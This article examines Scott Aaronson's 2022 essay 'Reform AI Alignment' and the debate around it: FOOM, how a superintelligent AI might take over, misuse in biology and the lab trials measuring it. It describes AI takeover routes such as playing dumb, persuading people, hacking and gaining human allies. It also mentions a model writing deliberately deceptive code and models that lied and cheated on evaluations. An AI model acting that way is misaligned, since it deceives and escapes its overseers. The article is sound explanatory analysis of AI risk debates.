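# Scott Aaronson's 2022 essay "Reform AI Alignment"

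## How the essay came about and what the two labels mean

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson posted the short essay *Reform AI Alignment* on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, on November 20, 2022. In it he divided people who worry about the dangers of artificial intelligence into two camps, "Orthodox" and "Reform," named after two branches of Judaism. He listed eight differences between them and counted himself among the Reform. Most of the arguing happened afterward, in a thread of some 190 responses where he answered many of his critics at length.

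Aaronson is a professor at the University of Texas at Austin who studies computational complexity, or how much time, memory and other resources it takes to solve a problem. He has spent most of his career on quantum computers. He was interested in AI early on but gave it up. In a podcast interview with Filan (2023), he recalled that machine learning had frustrated him as a graduate student because he could not make clean mathematical statements about the questions he cared about. When he wrote the essay, he was nearly halfway through a year at OpenAI, the company that made the text model GPT-3 and the image model DALL-E 2.

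AI alignment is the problem of making very capable AI systems act in line with human values, and the field that studies it has the same name. The first difficulty is that people's instructions rarely capture everything they want. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, a column by Melanie Mitchell, describes a programmer who connected a Roomba vacuum cleaner to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalized collisions of the front bumper. The Roomba started driving backward. In a catastrophic version, a thought experiment used by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, someone tells a superintelligent AI to make as many paper clips as possible, the AI acquires all the world's resources to do it, and humanity dies out. AI safety is the wider field, which also covers the misuse of present systems. Aaronson prefers to call the research "AI safety", though he doesn't much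 care which name is used.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer most closely tied to the catastrophic version, has warned for more than twenty years that AI could kill everyone. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), originally called the Singularity Institute, and from about 2006 he set out his views in a long series of blog posts known as the "Sequences." Many of their readers also read Aaronson.

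### Fifteen years at arm's length

Aaronson therefore knew about the movement almost from the start, but he stayed out of it. He never thought superhuman AI was impossible. He told Filan that the human brain is constrained by a limited energy supply and the need to fit through the birth canal, and he saw no reason to think it was the most intelligent thing that physics allows. He objected that even if the danger was real, it was unclear to him what anyone should do about it at the time.

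Aaronson asked the question because he thought researchers need experiments, or failing that a rigorous mathematical theory, to show them when they are wrong. Quantum computing had the theory decades before it had interesting machines, while deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data, had experiments but hardly any theory. Alignment seemed to him to have neither. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson (2022) warned that a field in that state runs "a severe risk of falling into cult-like dynamics," where people work on whatever the leaders call important. He also disliked the movement's emphasis on secrecy, the idea that a rational elite should solve the problem without publishing its progress.

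Meanwhile, people Aaronson knew were moving into AI safety. Paul Christiano, who had taken his quantum complexity course at MIT and written a paper on quantum money with him, left quantum computing for alignment and helped start OpenAI's safety group. Stuart Russell, who had taught Aaronson at Berkeley, also turned to AI safety.

Aaronson's invitation to work at OpenAI came through his blog. Several commenters asked what it would take to get him to work on alignment. One of them, as he recalled to Filan, asked when he would stop wasting his life on quantum computing. Aaronson treated the question as an amusing hypothetical and replied that money was not the main thing. He would need a technical question, even a small one, that someone might be able to answer and on which he had an unusual angle. Jan Leike, who led the safety group at OpenAI, saw the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was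 serious. Aaronson doubted that a quantum theorist would be of any use, and he could not leave Austin, where he had two young children, a research group and a wife who is also a professor. OpenAI offered to let him work remotely, keep running his quantum group and skip teaching for a year.

Aaronson announced the leave in *OpenAI!* in mid-June 2022 and explained why he had changed his mind. Part of the reason was that Christiano and others had laid the foundations of a mathematical theory, which he considered about as primitive as the Web was in 1992. The larger part was the existence of systems like GPT-3 and DALL-E 2, which he had not predicted by 2022. Researchers could now test their intuitions on something real, and worrying about much more capable AI, which had once seemed to him like science fiction, now seemed prudent.

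Aaronson noticed an irony in the timing. On June 5, Yudkowsky (2022) had published *AGI ruin*, a "list of lethalities" giving reasons why artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) would kill everyone. Yudkowsky calls the list poorly organized and says he published it because publishing nothing seemed less dignified. After years of urging everyone to work on the problem, he now saw almost no promising research, while Aaronson, who had held back, found the research exciting. Aaronson told this story often, and Filan corrected it on one point, pointing out that Yudkowsky still wants people to try. Aaronson agreed that by Yudkowsky's reckoning even a rise in the chance of survival from 0.001% to 0.002% would be worth the work.

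Other critics asked why Aaronson had waited until the subject was respectable. In an update of June 18, he admitted that he had. He could think of almost no research program that had succeeded over decades against the opposition of mainstream science, so he argued that the best time to join a fringe topic was when one could foresee its path into the mainstream. He had joined quantum computing at such a time, as a teenager. He admitted that the argument might be self-serving. It also partly explains the essay, since several of the traits he later called Reform, such as work on existing systems and ties to mainstream science, were his own conditions for joining the field.

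Aaronson was not a full convert. Later that June he debated the psychologist Steven Pinker, who considers "general intelligence" a meaningless concept. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Aaronson (2022) defended the idea of superintelligence by imagining an AI that thinks whatever Einstein would have thought, a thousand times faster. He closed by saying that he was giving the subject "for now, only a year." In the essay's comment thread he called his position "the curse of the moderate" because he had to persuade Pinker's side that superhuman AI made sense as an idea, and Yudkowsky's side that it would not lead almost automatically to a sudden takeover.

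### The charge of religion

"Reform AI Alignment" appeared on November 20, 2022, shortly after the collapse of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. The collapse ended a large source of funding for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and takes AI risk seriously. In the essay, Aaronson described himself as "still reeling." He had thought of entering his ideas in an essay contest run by the FTX Future Fund, but the fund no longer existed, so he presented them in a lecture to his university's effective altruist club instead. OpenAI released ChatGPT ten days after the essay appeared, so Aaronson and his first readers were arguing about systems that most people had never tried.

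Aaronson began with the common accusation that AI alignment is a modern end-times religion, complete with prophets, scriptures and a god who has not arrived yet. He had said similar things himself. Besides his remark about cult-like dynamics, he described the early work to Filan as "almost a form of theology," though he did not mean this as an insult, since theology is the old word for reasoning about a mind far greater than one's own.

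The first of Aaronson's two answers was that technology advances whether or not anyone believes in it. Airplanes resemble the dream of Icarus, but they exist, and so did GPT-3 and DALL-E 2. He thought it was already settled that the successors of these AI systems would change civilization at least as much as the Internet had.

Two commenters pointed out that technology does depend on belief, because nobody builds what everybody thinks impossible. One of them, Peter Haugen, suggested saying instead that belief can help bring a machine into existence, as it did for the Apollo program, but no amount of belief will produce the wolf Fenrir of Norse myth. With that amendment the first answer holds, but it shows only that the subject matter of alignment is real. A person could grant that and still regard the prophecy of doom as a religious belief, and Aaronson himself said that powerful AI need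 not turn the earth into paper clips.

In his second answer, he joked that if alignment is a religion, it has grown large enough to have a Reform branch beside the original Orthodox one, which Yudkowsky and MIRI typify. He left the founding of a Conservative branch to the future. He also claimed that a large fraction of the safety researchers in universities and companies already belonged to the Reform branch, though this was his impression and he gave no count. Within two days, in an update of November 22, he reported that the theoretical computer scientist Boaz Barak, with Ben Edelman, had just published a long essay that coincidentally reached strikingly similar views. But Barak is an old friend from Aaronson's own discipline, so their agreement is weak evidence about the rest of the field.

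Orthodox Jews believe that Jewish law comes from God and still binds Jews. Reform Judaism, which began in nineteenth-century Germany, treats the law as a developing tradition, stresses its ethical teaching and lets individuals decide much of what to observe. The comparison partly fits Aaronson's two camps, which share a founder and a body of early writing. The Reform camp follows the founder's teaching less strictly and is more comfortable in the institutions around it. When a commenter accused Aaronson of joining only once the subject had gained status, he answered that he was happy to respect Yudkowsky as a Reform Jew respects Moses.

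Other parts of the religious analogy fit poorly. The AI camps disagree largely about forecasts, which events can prove wrong, whereas no experiment will decide whether God gave the law. It is also doubtful that Aaronson's camp is a branch of the same faith. A commenter called "ultimaniacy" thought a better comparison was "cultural Christians", who find good advice in the Gospels without accepting the core tenets. The commenter argued that Yudkowsky's view rests on two claims, that AI will very quickly become overwhelmingly powerful and that the default result is extinction. Without those claims, only the ordinary advice to be careful with new technology remains. That is too strong as a description of Aaronson, who did consider a hostile AI possible, but the objection is relevant because the word "Reform" implies that the two camps agree on the essentials.

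### The eight differences

Aaronson called his list "incomplete but hopefully representative." In shortened form, and in his order, it runs as follows.

| | Orthodox | Reform |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few elite engineers will decide whether humanity survives | AI is one of several grave risks, all tied together |
| 2 | Public outreach has limited value | Seeking broad public support is close to a moral duty |
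| 3 | The danger is almost entirely an AI that pursues its own goals against human interests | Bad people armed with powerful AI are at least as great a worry |
| 4 | Safety research on present systems is of limited interest | Such research is one of the only ways to get feedback from the world |
| 5 | The worst fear is "FOOM," a leap from harmless-looking to deadly in hours or days | The worst fear is a slow disaster that people see coming and fail to prevent |
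| 6 | A "pivotal act," one drastic step, may have to stop anyone from ever building a misaligned AI | Such an act might cause the calamity |
| 7 | The norms of mainstream science are too slow | Mainstream science has to come on board |
| 8 | Pure intelligence would be enough to take over the world | An AI would also need power, physical tools and probably human allies |

In the comments, Aaronson half-jokingly added a ninth difference between the two camps. He said Reform people feel a constant urge to explain the basics to people who find those basics ridiculous, while the Orthodox are sure enough of the basics to ignore the ridicule and debate the finer points.

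The list does not include concern about the harms of present systems, such as biased or abusive output, although Aaronson had this concern from the beginning. In the June announcement he described two communities in bitter conflict, one worried about racial and gender bias in machine learning and the other about superhuman AI, and said he saw them as two ends of one continuum. In the November lecture he used the word "reform" for a field that would cover that whole range and make progress that other scientists could recognize. By the following May this had become the main sense of the label. *Reform AI Alignment* (Aaronson, 2023), a set of slides for a talk in Montenegro, compares his position with both "AI ethics" and "AI alignment" and sums it up with the motto "Whatever the worry, start where you can make progress!" Someone could accept that motto and still hold the Orthodox view on half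 the items in the table.

### Whether the labels are fair

Many readers held mixed views. A commenter called Ilio sided with Reform on five items on the list, Orthodox on two and neither on one. Another, who signed as "I," agreed that people in the field form clusters, some much more pessimistic than others, but thought Aaronson's descriptions "don't cut between the clusters, but through them." Many who do not expect doom are still wary of public advocacy, and some who fear a misaligned superintelligence expect a large government project to build it.

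Connor Flexman, who leaned Reform on many of the items, objected instead that the essay set up two group identities and pitted them against each other, which turned attention to politics and away from the problem. He also called the Orthodox descriptions "moral strawmen" because, although they might be roughly accurate, they made the people who held those views sound arrogant and elitist. He feared that even if public opinion could do little to help align an AI, nobody could say so after an essay like this one without inviting moral criticism. If someone from the Orthodox side had written such a list about the Reform, he would have considered it "a serious potshot."

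The labels also favor the Reform side. "Reform" suggests repairing something defective, while "orthodox" suggests conformity. Aaronson chose both words and used "we" only for the Reform camp.

The most detailed reply came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, who defended the Orthodox position item by item. He judged the first four items "a bit lopsided/biased but basically right" and the last four "unfair mischaracterizations." Aaronson answered that the corrections to items 5 through 8 were quibbles, since Kokotajlo had not denied that the camps divide along those lines. He added that he had never argued that the Reform side was right and had only suggested his leanings, "writing checks that will need to be cashed later." The essay does contain very little argument, but this does not answer Flexman's point, which was about tone.

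Kokotajlo took it in good humor. He agreed about the broad outline of the divide and advised anyone curious about the Orthodox position to hear it from someone who holds it. But he said that he and Yudkowsky were both Reform on one question under item 2, whether experts may act in ways they could not defend to the public. On the timing of the danger, he wrote that he would be Reform if he expected powerful AI to take as long as Aaronson did, so his position there depended on a forecast rather than a doctrine. The labels work tolerably well as names for two ends of a range of opinion, but much less well as names for two groups of people.

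The labels were still useful, partly because opinions on different questions tend to go together for good reasons. Someone who expects human-level AI to come from larger versions of present models, for instance, has more reason to do safety research on those models. Newcomers who think the field is a single camp can also learn from the labels that it has at least two, and that they can take the risk seriously without accepting the field's most radical claims. For example, a commenter called J, who was more skeptical of AI risk than most, had assumed that nearly everyone in the field was Orthodox and felt "a little at ease" on learning otherwise.

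Skeptics also used the labels. Hyman Rosen, who thought the whole study of AI risk a waste of time, wrote in the thread that he liked the analogy because both sides were wrong in AI, as in Judaism. In her Quanta Magazine column of December 13, 2022, Mitchell wrote that to many outsiders AI alignment looks like a religion, with "revered leaders, unquestioned doctrine and devoted disciples." She supported the comparison by citing Aaronson on the Orthodox and Reform branches of "the AI alignment faith." Aaronson had made the joke less than a month earlier, in answer to the charge that AI alignment was a religion.

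## Four disagreements about how AI could cause a catastrophe

Items 1, 3, 5 and 8 on Aaronson's list are forecasts about how a disaster would happen, so evidence could in principle support or undermine them. They are also interdependent, since how much AI matters compared with other dangers depends on who would do the harm, how quickly, and how much a clever machine could do without help.

### One danger or many

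On item 1, Aaronson wrote that for the Orthodox, climate change, the future of American democracy and a war over Taiwan matter only through their effect on the elite engineers who build AI over the next decade or two. He argued that the dangers affect one another. For example, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan might change which world power gets the most advanced chips for training AI, which are made by the Taiwanese company TSMC. In his interview with Filan, he added that AI can also affect the risk of war. The United States had restricted chip sales to China partly because of AI, and this might make China more aggressive toward Taiwan.

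A commenter called jeromy objected that TSMC depends on equipment and materials from the United States and Japan, so an invader would not capture the supply of the best chips. The correction is fair, though an invasion could still cut everyone else off from those chips. A bigger problem is that the example doesn't separate the two camps. If Taiwan matters because it affects who builds the most powerful AI, it matters for the reason the Orthodox allow.

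Kokotajlo told Aaronson to "crunch the numbers." He thought the risks from climate change, engineered disease and nuclear war were large in absolute terms but small compared with the risk from misaligned AI, and that dangers are not equal just because they interact. He also rejected the word "elite," since the Orthodox claim is only that a good future requires the thousand or so engineers at the AI labs to do a good job on safety.

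Aaronson replied that this calculation was circular. He expected AI's poor connections to the physical world to limit it severely for at least the next century. Even an AI that wanted to kill everyone would mostly have to work through dangers that people already know, such as pandemics, nuclear weapons and runaway climate change, perhaps by persuading people to make them worse. Existing knowledge of those dangers would therefore still be useful. This gives item 1 a practical implication that the Taiwan example lacks. If Aaronson is right, a country that can stop a pandemic is also safer from AI.

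But much depends on the prediction that AI will stay physically weak for "at least the next century." Another commenter, Zack M. Davis, asked how well people in 1922 would have predicted the limits of machinery in 2022. Kokotajlo said that if powerful AI really were a hundred years away, the Reform position would be right on nearly everything. More generally, Aaronson was doubtful because he knew of no case where anyone had forecast the whole future of civilization from a single technology. That is an equally good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom and confident predictions that AI will stay physically weak for a century.

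Officials now see danger in some of the areas that Aaronson named. On October 13, 2026, Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) reports that AI developers and the British and American government institutes that test AI also treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. These warnings support the claim that AI is closely tied to older dangers. They are much weaker evidence that a far more capable AI would pose only those dangers, because officials plan for the attacks they can imagine.

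### A malicious person or a misaligned machine

On item 3, the Reform do not rule out the misaligned agentic AI that the Orthodox fear, but they expect people using AI as a weapon to become an existential danger much earlier.

Kokotajlo accepted that his side worried almost entirely about the AI itself, and asked how much earlier AI would be able to destroy the world with the help of bad people than on its own. He guessed about a year. He thought there might be a 5% chance that people would use AI to destroy the world during that year, which was terrifying but well below the risk from misaligned AI afterward. Aaronson guessed that the gap would be decades.

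Neither man derived his number, but the gap between them explains most of the disagreement. Suppose Kokotajlo's 5% a year is correct and stays constant. If the dangerous period lasts one year, misuse is the smaller problem. If it lasts twenty years, the chance of catastrophe compounds to about 64%, and misuse looks at least as frightening as anything that might follow. Someone could therefore accept Kokotajlo's yearly estimate and still share Aaronson's ranking.

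When a commenter, Davide Orsucci, asked for his odds, Aaronson followed the philosopher Toby Ord in giving at least a one-in-six chance of human extinction from all causes within the next century. He thought AI would more likely than not play a part in any extinction, simply because he expected it to play a part in everything before long. He still considered people misusing AI a far likelier cause than an AI acting alone, and said we would be lucky to survive long enough for that to change. Aaronson used Ord's total without adopting his ranking of the causes. Orsucci pointed out that Ord put the risk from AI at around 10%, which is more than half of one in six.

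He was also reluctant to state such odds. When several people asked for his probability that a misaligned AI would kill everyone, he joked that such questions were a central reason he had avoided the field for fifteen years. He said that if he had special insight into the future, he would be a rich investor and not a professor. More seriously, he invoked "Knightian uncertainty," economists' term for uncertainty that nobody can reduce to known odds. When he did give a number, he kept it separate from the claims for which he had careful arguments. The one in six is best read as an expression of general pessimism. He said he would give civilization a significant chance of destroying itself even without AI.

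Researchers can test whether AI already gives malicious people dangerous abilities, and they have tested this most in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models without the usual safety filters.

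Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. But people with AI tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

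With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Its results make it unlikely that these models gave these novices a very large benefit, but they can't rule out a moderate one. The benefit looks much larger for tasks done on a computer. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of such tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

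Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that participants' lack of hands-on skill, which AI can't supply, only partly explains this result. They reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the core tasks, choosing the right pieces of DNA and joining them. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the correct ones, but many of them had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. The AI models had often given bad advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The hands-on barrier was therefore real, but lower than the headline result implied. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that the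 simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills.

In a more recent trial, the developer Reflection tested whether its Beam model gave novices more help than a rival model, Kimi K3, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gave material help. But the trial could easily have missed a real effect, because the sample was small, one participant's result was far from the rest, and nobody did any laboratory work.

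It may also be more important to watch people with some university training in biology than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that these users may gain more from AI, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had blocked scientists who used them in ways that "could support biological weapons development," according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). The quoted phrase doesn't establish what the scientists intended.

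Misuse is therefore already a practical problem, as Aaronson expected. But none of these studies measures the ability to destroy the world, and Aaronson told Filan that the first serious harms would be far less severe than that. Kokotajlo also thought misuse would come first. He and Aaronson disagreed about how much earlier it would come, and studies of misuse can show only when it began.

### How fast the danger would arrive

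On item 5, Aaronson compared the slow disaster feared by the Reform camp to climate change, which well-informed people see coming decades ahead but can't prevent because they can't align everyone's incentives.

Kokotajlo objected to Aaronson's timescale of "hours or days" for FOOM, the Orthodox alternative. He said that even Yudkowsky often mentioned longer periods, such as six months, and that he himself expected it to take between a few months and a few years. Aaronson remembered Yudkowsky talking about hours or days when he was writing the Sequences, and asked whether anyone could find the passage. He then proposed that a rise taking a year or less would count as FOOM, one taking ten years or more would not, and anything in between would be indeterminate. He put himself firmly on the slow side. Kokotajlo was delighted with the definition because it exposed a real disagreement. Based on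 his own modeling and other people's, he was fairly confident that the rise would take less than ten years, and he thought it could easily take less than one. He wrote that he would be Reform if he were confident that it would take more than ten.

It is easy to confuse how long the world must wait for very powerful AI with how long the rise takes once it begins. Someone could expect the rise to begin in fifty years and then take six months. Aaronson's "decades" mostly concern the wait, while his definition of FOOM concerns the rise. The definition also omits the starting point of the rise. If the rise began with GPT-3 in 2020, a one-year FOOM is already impossible. If it begins only when AI can do all the research needed to improve AI, it may not have begun yet.

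In the interview with Filan, Aaronson said he expected a gradual rise mainly because he found it more plausible that the ability to deceive would grow like any other ability. If AI instead jumped from harmless to secretly plotting, he said, he would agree with Yudkowsky that humanity was doomed. He described a request to GPT for a sorting program that would treat the number five differently without a reader of the code noticing. GPT wrote a program with a condition named "not five" that was true when the number was five. Aaronson compared this to a preschooler's deceit. He expected the world to see AI with the cunning of an elementary school student before it saw anything worse, and to learn from each stage.

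This expectation about skill is reasonable, but people notice only the lies that fail. An AI that gets steadily better at lying will seem to stop lying once it can fool the people checking, so a gradual change in ability could still look sudden to people.

The need for computing power may also limit how far an AI can improve itself. In the classic story of FOOM, an AI rewrites its own code, becomes smarter, and so can rewrite the code again. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, published the same week as Aaronson's essay, Barak and Edelman answered that there may be "scaling laws" that tie an AI's performance to the amount of data and computing power behind it. If so, an AI that wanted to become much smarter would need more chips and electricity, which take time to acquire. This is a strong objection to unlimited improvement, but a weaker one to improvement that goes far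 enough to be dangerous, because a better method can get more out of the same chips. For example, in the Chinchilla results that Barak and Edelman cited, DeepMind's researchers found that they could train a better model with the same computing power by making it smaller and giving it more data.

A slow rise would not necessarily be safe either. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of alignment, argued in the thread that people would gradually put AI in charge of everything because it was better and cheaper, patching each accident and then forgetting it. By the time the AI systems turned against them, the systems would already control the machinery that people need to survive. Her scenario starts as the slow disaster that the Reform camp fears and ends with the misaligned AI that the Orthodox camp fears. How fast AI rises and who or what causes the catastrophe are separate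 questions, although Aaronson's list makes it natural to answer them together.

The biology trial gives a small indication of how quickly AI improves. Within little more than a year of the trial, AI models had stopped making several of the mistakes that had misled its participants. This looks like ordinary improvement, which fits Aaronson's picture better than a leap in hours would. But the trial ended in August 2025, and Rodriguez and colleagues published their explanation of it in November 2026, more than fourteen months later. A rise lasting a year, which Aaronson counts as FOOM, could have begun and finished in that time. Even a rise of two or three years, which he left indeterminate, would give scientists time for only a couple of such studies, whereas they could study a slower disaster for decades.

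### What intelligence can do by itself

On item 8, Aaronson called the Orthodox "maximalists" about pure intelligence. He said they imagine an AI using the internet to trick a laboratory into building tiny robots that obey the AI. He answered that, "just like in high school," intelligence has limits.

Kokotajlo replied that of course an AI would need a source of power and a way to act on the physical world. The Orthodox claim is that a sufficiently smart AI could get both fairly easily by playing dumb, seeming nice, persuading people or hacking computers. He suspected the real disagreement was about how hard it would be for an AI to find human allies.

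The phrase about high school drew the most criticism. John Lawrence Aspden, who called himself an elder of the "ultra-orthodox church," answered that pure intelligence had worked very well for him in high school. He asked where charisma, humor, leadership and the wisdom to know when to fight could be, if not in the brain. Kosoy made the same point more soberly, arguing that people associate intelligence with nerds, but that nothing would stop a single AI from combining the talents of a brilliant scientist, a charismatic politician, a shrewd businessman and a military strategist.

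Aaronson responded by asking why Fields medalists, the winners of the most famous prize in mathematics, don't rule the world. If the reason is that the rich and powerful have some other gift that also counts as intelligence, he argued, then the word just means the ability to attain wealth and power, and we might as well say so. Kosoy accepted this almost completely. She said that in discussions of AI risk, intelligence has always meant the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, under uncertainty about the world. Another commenter, OhMyGoodness, gave the simpler explanation that mathematicians mostly enjoy mathematics and don't want to rule anything.

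At the end of the thread, Aaronson offered another example, company heads, against what he took to be a central Orthodox intuition, that a superhuman AI would never submit to people less intelligent than itself. Most big companies, he said, have many employees who are smarter than the chief executive but still take orders. Those who reach the top seem able to convince enough people that they share those people's values. Intelligence sometimes helps with this, he said, and sometimes a lack of it helps. Kosoy replied that the Orthodox have no such intuition. In her view, an AI that wants paper clips does not resent taking orders. It searches for plans that lead to paper clips, and some of those plans are bad for people. She also asked whether the ability to convince others was not itself the product of a mind.

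Aaronson can answer the first part of this reply. Kosoy's definition of intelligence, which includes charisma and political skill, makes the Orthodox conclusion easier to reach from the premise that AI will become superintelligent. But it also makes that premise much harder to establish, because a machine that is superb at mathematics and programming may still be mediocre at winning people over. Aaronson has no comparable answer to the second part. If people give power to whoever seems to share their values, an AI can gain power by seeming to share them, and developers already train AI to be agreeable and helpful.

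He also offered little argument against Kokotajlo's and Kosoy's expectation that people would hand AI what it needed, and he came close to predicting it himself. In the thread he asked one skeptic how long it would be before companies built language models that could remember things, run code and use the internet on their own. A few months later he told Filan that models would have to become more agentic to be really useful, and that economic pressure would push them that way. These abilities make the need for human allies a much weaker protection than item 8 suggests, though they do not give an AI factories or armies.

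Aaronson's argument about physical bottlenecks is stronger. Aspden asked him to imagine doing a year's work every thirty seconds, which is roughly what thinking a million times faster would mean. Such a mind could plan many experiments in an afternoon, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow. Yudkowsky still disagrees. In their 2025 book, he and Nate Soares guess that a superintelligent AI would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and could then design new forms of life. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* calls this ironic, because Yudkowsky and Soares argue early in the same book that AI models are too complex for their makers to design them to behave predictably. Living things are also complex, so a designer, however intelligent, would probably have to build some and see what happened.

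Barak and Edelman developed Aaronson's leaning into a fuller argument. They assumed for the sake of argument that AI would far surpass people in many fields, and even that someone would build an AI with long-term goals of its own. They then asked whether that AI would win against humans using powerful AI tools that pursue only short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing software. They imagined two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. They doubted that the second would have much of an advantage, because the world is chaotic and being clever helps less the further ahead anyone plans. Similarly, complex weather models are far better than simple ones at forecasting the next few days, but only slightly better much further ahead.

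They cited Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while the heads of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above. If the ability to process information quickly were the key to leadership, they argued, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. They also doubted that a superintelligent AI could manipulate people at will, arguing that a person's greater intelligence is little help in talking a dog out of a bone.

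The Swedish figures are better evidence than the Fields medalists because they cover whole professions instead of a few eccentrics. But they only compare people with other people, within a narrow range, and they show who gets to lead, not what a far more capable mind could do in the same job. The argument from chaos also has a gap, because a strategist doesn't have to foresee everything if it can act, see what happens and correct itself. An AI that did this faster than its opponents would have an advantage even if its long-range forecasts were no better than theirs.

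The argument depends most on the short-term tools staying on the human side. Barak and Edelman thought they would, because an AI programmer rewarded separately for each task has no reason to sabotage one task for the sake of later ones. In a footnote they conceded that this kind of training might accidentally produce long-term goals, but they thought preventing this would be easier than aligning an AI built to have such goals. Since 2022, however, developers have increasingly trained language models to carry out long tasks on their own, because that makes them useful, as Aaronson had predicted. The human chief executive in the thought experiment would now have to ask whether the AI engineers and advisers were still short-term tools.

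## Four disagreements about how to reduce the risk

The only way to find out whether an AI used as an engineer or adviser is a safe tool is to test it. Item 4 on Aaronson's list concerns how much tests on present systems can teach us about future ones, and most of his argument depends on it. Items 2, 6 and 7 concern who should act on the danger: the public, a few people taking one drastic step, or mainstream science.

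### Learning from the systems that exist

Item 4 rests on Aaronson's rule that a science needs experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory. He told Filan that either one is "something external to yourself that can tell you when you were wrong." By his account, alignment had neither until models like GPT-3 let researchers test safety measures, which is why he had stayed out of the field.

When scientists can neither test a problem nor define it exactly, Aaronson thought, they should break off a small piece that they can test or define, as string theorists have done in physics. Keeping a chatbot from giving advice on bomb-making is one such piece. It is far easier than controlling a superhuman AI, but people who can't do the first have little hope of doing the second. Aaronson compared this with the P versus NP problem in his own field, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are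 easy to check is also easy to solve. Researchers have overcome many obstacles that, as far as he can tell, anyone would have to overcome to reach an answer, and they still don't know how far away the answer is.

Kokotajlo agreed that feedback from reality was hard to get. He called this one of the main reasons for Orthodox pessimism, since people have a terrible record of solving problems without such feedback. But he asked how DALL-E's failures could show which methods would align an AI that might be trying to deceive its makers.

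Aaronson replied with four lessons from the previous few years. Machine learning does spectacularly well when it has a clear goal and plenty of data, and much less well when it lacks either. Art and intellectual work proved easier to automate than dependable physical work. A little reinforcement learning, or training by reward, suppressed a surprising amount of bad behavior in InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. And when a language model gives false answers, researchers can sometimes look inside it and find something like its "true beliefs."

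The first two lessons are about what AI can do, and only the last two are about controlling it. The fourth came from an experiment that Aaronson described in his November lecture. If a user gives a model a series of wrong answers, such as that the earth is flat, the model continues the pattern with more wrong answers. The researchers found that its inner layers still represented the right answer, which the later layers overrode. Aaronson found this very exciting, but he warned that nobody knew why it worked or whether it would work elsewhere. The network might also be representing what its training text treated as true, which could be false. Kokotajlo was excited too, and thought it was the only item on the list that might count as major progress toward an AI that is smarter than people and still safe.

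His main objection was that the methods that improve the behavior of present models would stop working on much smarter ones. To identify such methods, Kosoy proposed that researchers ask whether a method makes a system safe for some general reason, or only because the system isn't yet smart enough to fool them. In the second case, the method is a temporary fix, and it may even speed up AI by removing an obstacle to progress. Aaronson had already admitted that alignment research overlaps with work on making AI more capable. OpenAI had classed InstructGPT as alignment research, and it ended up making GPT more capable.

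Aaronson answered the main objection by arguing that AIs' ability to deceive would grow gradually, so researchers could practice on AIs that were still bad at lying. He doubted FOOM for the same reason. As evidence that abilities grow this way, he told Filan how GPT had learned mathematics. Early versions struggled with the most basic problems, and later ones could do high school problems but not competition problems. He said he had seen the same mistakes in a thousand exams, "right down to the tone of blithe self-confidence."

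Aaronson also argued that if present models will develop continuously into a truly dangerous AI, then present safety measures should develop similarly into the ones people will need. If the models don't develop that way, he said, there may be less to worry about. The first claim is reasonable, but the second is not, because nobody would have practiced on a dangerous AI that did not develop from familiar systems, which is just what the Orthodox fear.

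Another difficulty is that, by Aaronson's own comparison, the most useful feedback comes from systems that are already somewhat dangerous. He likened AI safety to an old shower that runs freezing cold and may suddenly turn scalding. A person who doesn't turn the handle far enough to feel some warmth learns nothing and keeps turning. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI took the opposite view of the worst dangers, saying that the most worrying abilities "can't really be shown in a demo" and that by the time anyone can show them, it will be too late.

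In a 2025 blog post about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson wrote that AI models had already lied to people in pursuit of a goal and had cheated on the criteria used to evaluate them. This fits his forecast that people would catch AI lying before it became dangerous. Yet he gave this behavior as a reason to move toward the position of Yudkowsky, who had warned of it decades earlier.

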